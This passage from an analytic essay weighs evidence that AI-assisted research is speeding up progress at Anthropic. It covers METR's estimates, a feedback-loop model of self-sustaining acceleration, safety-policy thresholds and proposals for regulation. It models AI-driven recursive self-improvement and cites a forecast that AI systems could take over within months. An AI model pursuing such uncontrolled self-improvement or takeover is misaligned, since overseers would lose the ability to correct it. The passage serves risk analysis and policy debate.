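|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the old trend) | 1.8× | 2.4× | 3.3× |
| 3.6 months | 3.2× | 5.7× | 10× |
| 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time | 3.3× | 6.6× | 14× |
| 3.6 months, then 30% shorter each time | 3.8× | 15× | No limit |
| 1 month | 64× | 512× | 4,096× |

For growth in time horizons to become explosive within a year, each doubling would have to take about 30% less time than the one before. Public models show no sign of this yet. Their doubling time was about 3.5 months early in 2026 and 3.6 months in November. But after six months, time horizons on the explosive path would be only about a fifth longer than under steady doubling, a difference far smaller than METR's usual error. A company or government that waited to see compounding in time horizons would have only a few months left to respond.

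Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also revised their forecasts after METR's report. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario about AI automating its own development. They calculate that AI's current effect on Anthropic's pace, a speedup of about 1.7 times, is five months ahead of that scenario. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.

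The revision depends heavily on METR's central estimates. At the low end of the range METR considered unsurprising, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which removes most of the reason for the new dates.

METR gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks by the end of 2027. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that even if METR is right about the automation of AI research, its evidence doesn't show that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly master other fields, where progress may depend on collecting data that AI laboratories don't have. This objection seems strong, given how little progress METR found on tasks that no program can grade. But it applies only to forecasts of general superintelligence, and AI research itself could still speed up greatly.

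Other forecasters disagree widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Acceleration compounds only if better AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham modelled these two effects to test whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, in a paper that METR summarised in July 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

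Each stage can be given a number. Let *a* be the percentage increase in research labour when software efficiency rises by 1%, and *b* the percentage increase in research effort when labour rises by 1%. The third number is *r*, the returns to research. With a fixed supply of chips, progress keeps accelerating if

$$a \times b \times r > 1$$

Rough figures suggest that Anthropic does not meet this condition yet. The uplift reported by its staff rose from 2 to about 12 between late 2025 and autumn 2026. At METR's estimated pace, the company's index rose by about 29 points in a year. Using the conversion from Meta's Llama models, that is about ten doublings of effective compute, so each doubling raised uplift by about 19%. Using Ryan Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, this increases research effort by 10%.

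Suppose software efficiency grew tenfold a year before AI helped much. If research effort had to grow 1.6-fold a year to sustain that, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 15% harder. If effort had to triple every year, each doubling makes the next one 39% harder. In both cases, the extra 10% of effort is too little to offset the added difficulty, so progress would slow if the company stopped adding chips.

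The result changes if AI can do all the research, because each doubling of efficiency then raises research effort by 46%. That is enough for self-sustaining acceleration in both cases, though only barely in the second. It would not be enough if efficiency had grown only threefold a year while effort tripled. A company could therefore be well short of that point today and reach it fairly suddenly as AI takes over the last tasks that need people.

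Davidson considers METR's report a moderate reason to expect self-sustaining acceleration. He raised his estimate of the first stage most, because the extra research labour came from only about two years' worth of progress in capability. He changed his view of the second stage only slightly. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour evidently helps even when compute is scarce. A shortage of compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace. Some better methods may also work only in larger training runs, and a company with a fixed supply of chips would never find those.

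Davidson's argument about the third stage matters to anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup. If Anthropic's progress doubled with little extra labour from AI, each unit of research effort must be producing more progress than people thought, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. Higher returns to effort would strengthen the feedback loop once AI did provide more labour, so crediting human discoveries for the recent pace is only partly reassuring about the future. Davidson thinks the acceleration may or may not sustain itself, but that automating AI research would greatly speed up progress even if it did not.

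### Company thresholds

Whether a speedup meets the conditions in Anthropic's safety policy depends on its cause. Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version lists two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

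If larger training runs or human discoveries doubled the pace, the second condition would not be met and the policy's extra duties would not apply, even if the resulting models were just as capable. If measurement exaggerated the speedup, the first condition would not be met. METR's ratio of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, would be well below the threshold. The ratio also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI was 17 points a year, a current rate of 28.5 is 1.7 times that baseline, compared with 1.9 times the average of 15.

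The word "plausibly" makes the second condition easier to meet. Anthropic does not have to prove that AI caused the speedup, so disagreement about the cause is not a good reason to treat the threshold as uncrossed.

Part of the dispute comes from using different baselines. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before AI, and AI explains most of the increase, so both conditions seem to be met. But progress is only 1.7 times as fast as it would be today without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) uses the second baseline to describe the company's August position that AI had made research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI.

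According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report said its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Crossing it is a reason to prepare for danger that may not have arrived yet, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low.

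Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's report and the text of the policy, and Mowshowitz agrees. He accepts the company's decision on biological weapons and tentatively accepts its view that misalignment risk is low, so his objection to its decision on Mythos 5.2 does not come from a general distrust of its assessments. If METR's central estimates are right, Cotra and Mowshowitz have the better case under the policy's wording as Cotra reports it, but those estimates are too uncertain to settle the question.

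OpenAI set a much higher bar in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. That pace must last several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 in about four weeks. A doubling like the one METR estimates at Anthropic would fall far short of this.

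The framework's lower level, "High", does not depend on the pace of progress. A model reaches it by helping every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Applying this threshold doesn't require knowing what caused a jump, but it does require reliably measuring how much AI helps researchers, which is also hard.

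### Proposals for public rules

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to Brinsa, his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. His argument depends on AI-assisted research causing much of the progress. If larger training runs caused the jumps, a limit on their size would address the problem more directly.

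Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, since a halt by one company would just change who leads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same position in the company's filing to sell shares. Anthropic commits on its own to hosting outside evaluators, but wants the rest of its plan for pacing the frontier to apply to the whole industry. It is therefore asking the industry to slow a process that its own business depends on. In the filing, Anthropic describes "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

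How much a company would lose by pausing alone depends on what causes the jumps. If they come from spending, the company could resume with the same chips and soon catch up most of the way. If they come from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, its rivals' lead would keep growing during the pause. The feedback loop gives the strongest reason to slow down, but it also puts a company that pauses alone at the greatest disadvantage.

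An agreement would need measurements that companies could check. Anthropic has published several that might serve, including its capability index, pretraining losses, the share of research led by Claude and a snapshot of how it divides its compute. Pretraining losses help test whether better pretraining explains a jump, while the share of research led by AI is relevant to the feedback loop. None of them directly measures how much slower progress would be without AI.

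Many existing rules depend on training compute. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold. A compute threshold works best if size drives capability, but it can miss some of the most capable models if better data, RL and research methods now drive the jumps.

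Tadepalli favours rules that restrict experiment compute, because he thinks this compute accounts for a large part of Anthropic's acceleration. This assumes that faster researchers still need more chips to turn their ideas into progress. Such a limit would slow research by both people and AI, so no one would have to decide whether a person or an AI made a discovery. It would be less effective against a jump that came from scaling up methods a company had already tested. It would also be hard to enforce, because the same chips can run experiments, train a flagship model or serve customers, so an inspector would need records of what each job was for.

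Reporting rules could cover models that companies never release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August risk report disclosed Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic did not plan to release. A rule that takes effect only at release would never apply to it, even if Anthropic's researchers used it every day. Such reports matter most if AI-assisted research causes the jumps, because internal models then contribute to progress before the public sees them. The reports would also help test the other explanations. Mowshowitz, who relies on the unreleased models to rule out a single step in April, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for its evidence, including METR's full report.

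Lorica points out that regulators would first have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. A narrow definition would cover only models that run research by themselves, which METR found Anthropic's models could not yet do for the most important parts of training. Under that definition, a company could double its pace with AI's help without having to report it. A broad definition would include people who use AI to write and test code faster, which METR thinks accounts for most of the current speedup.
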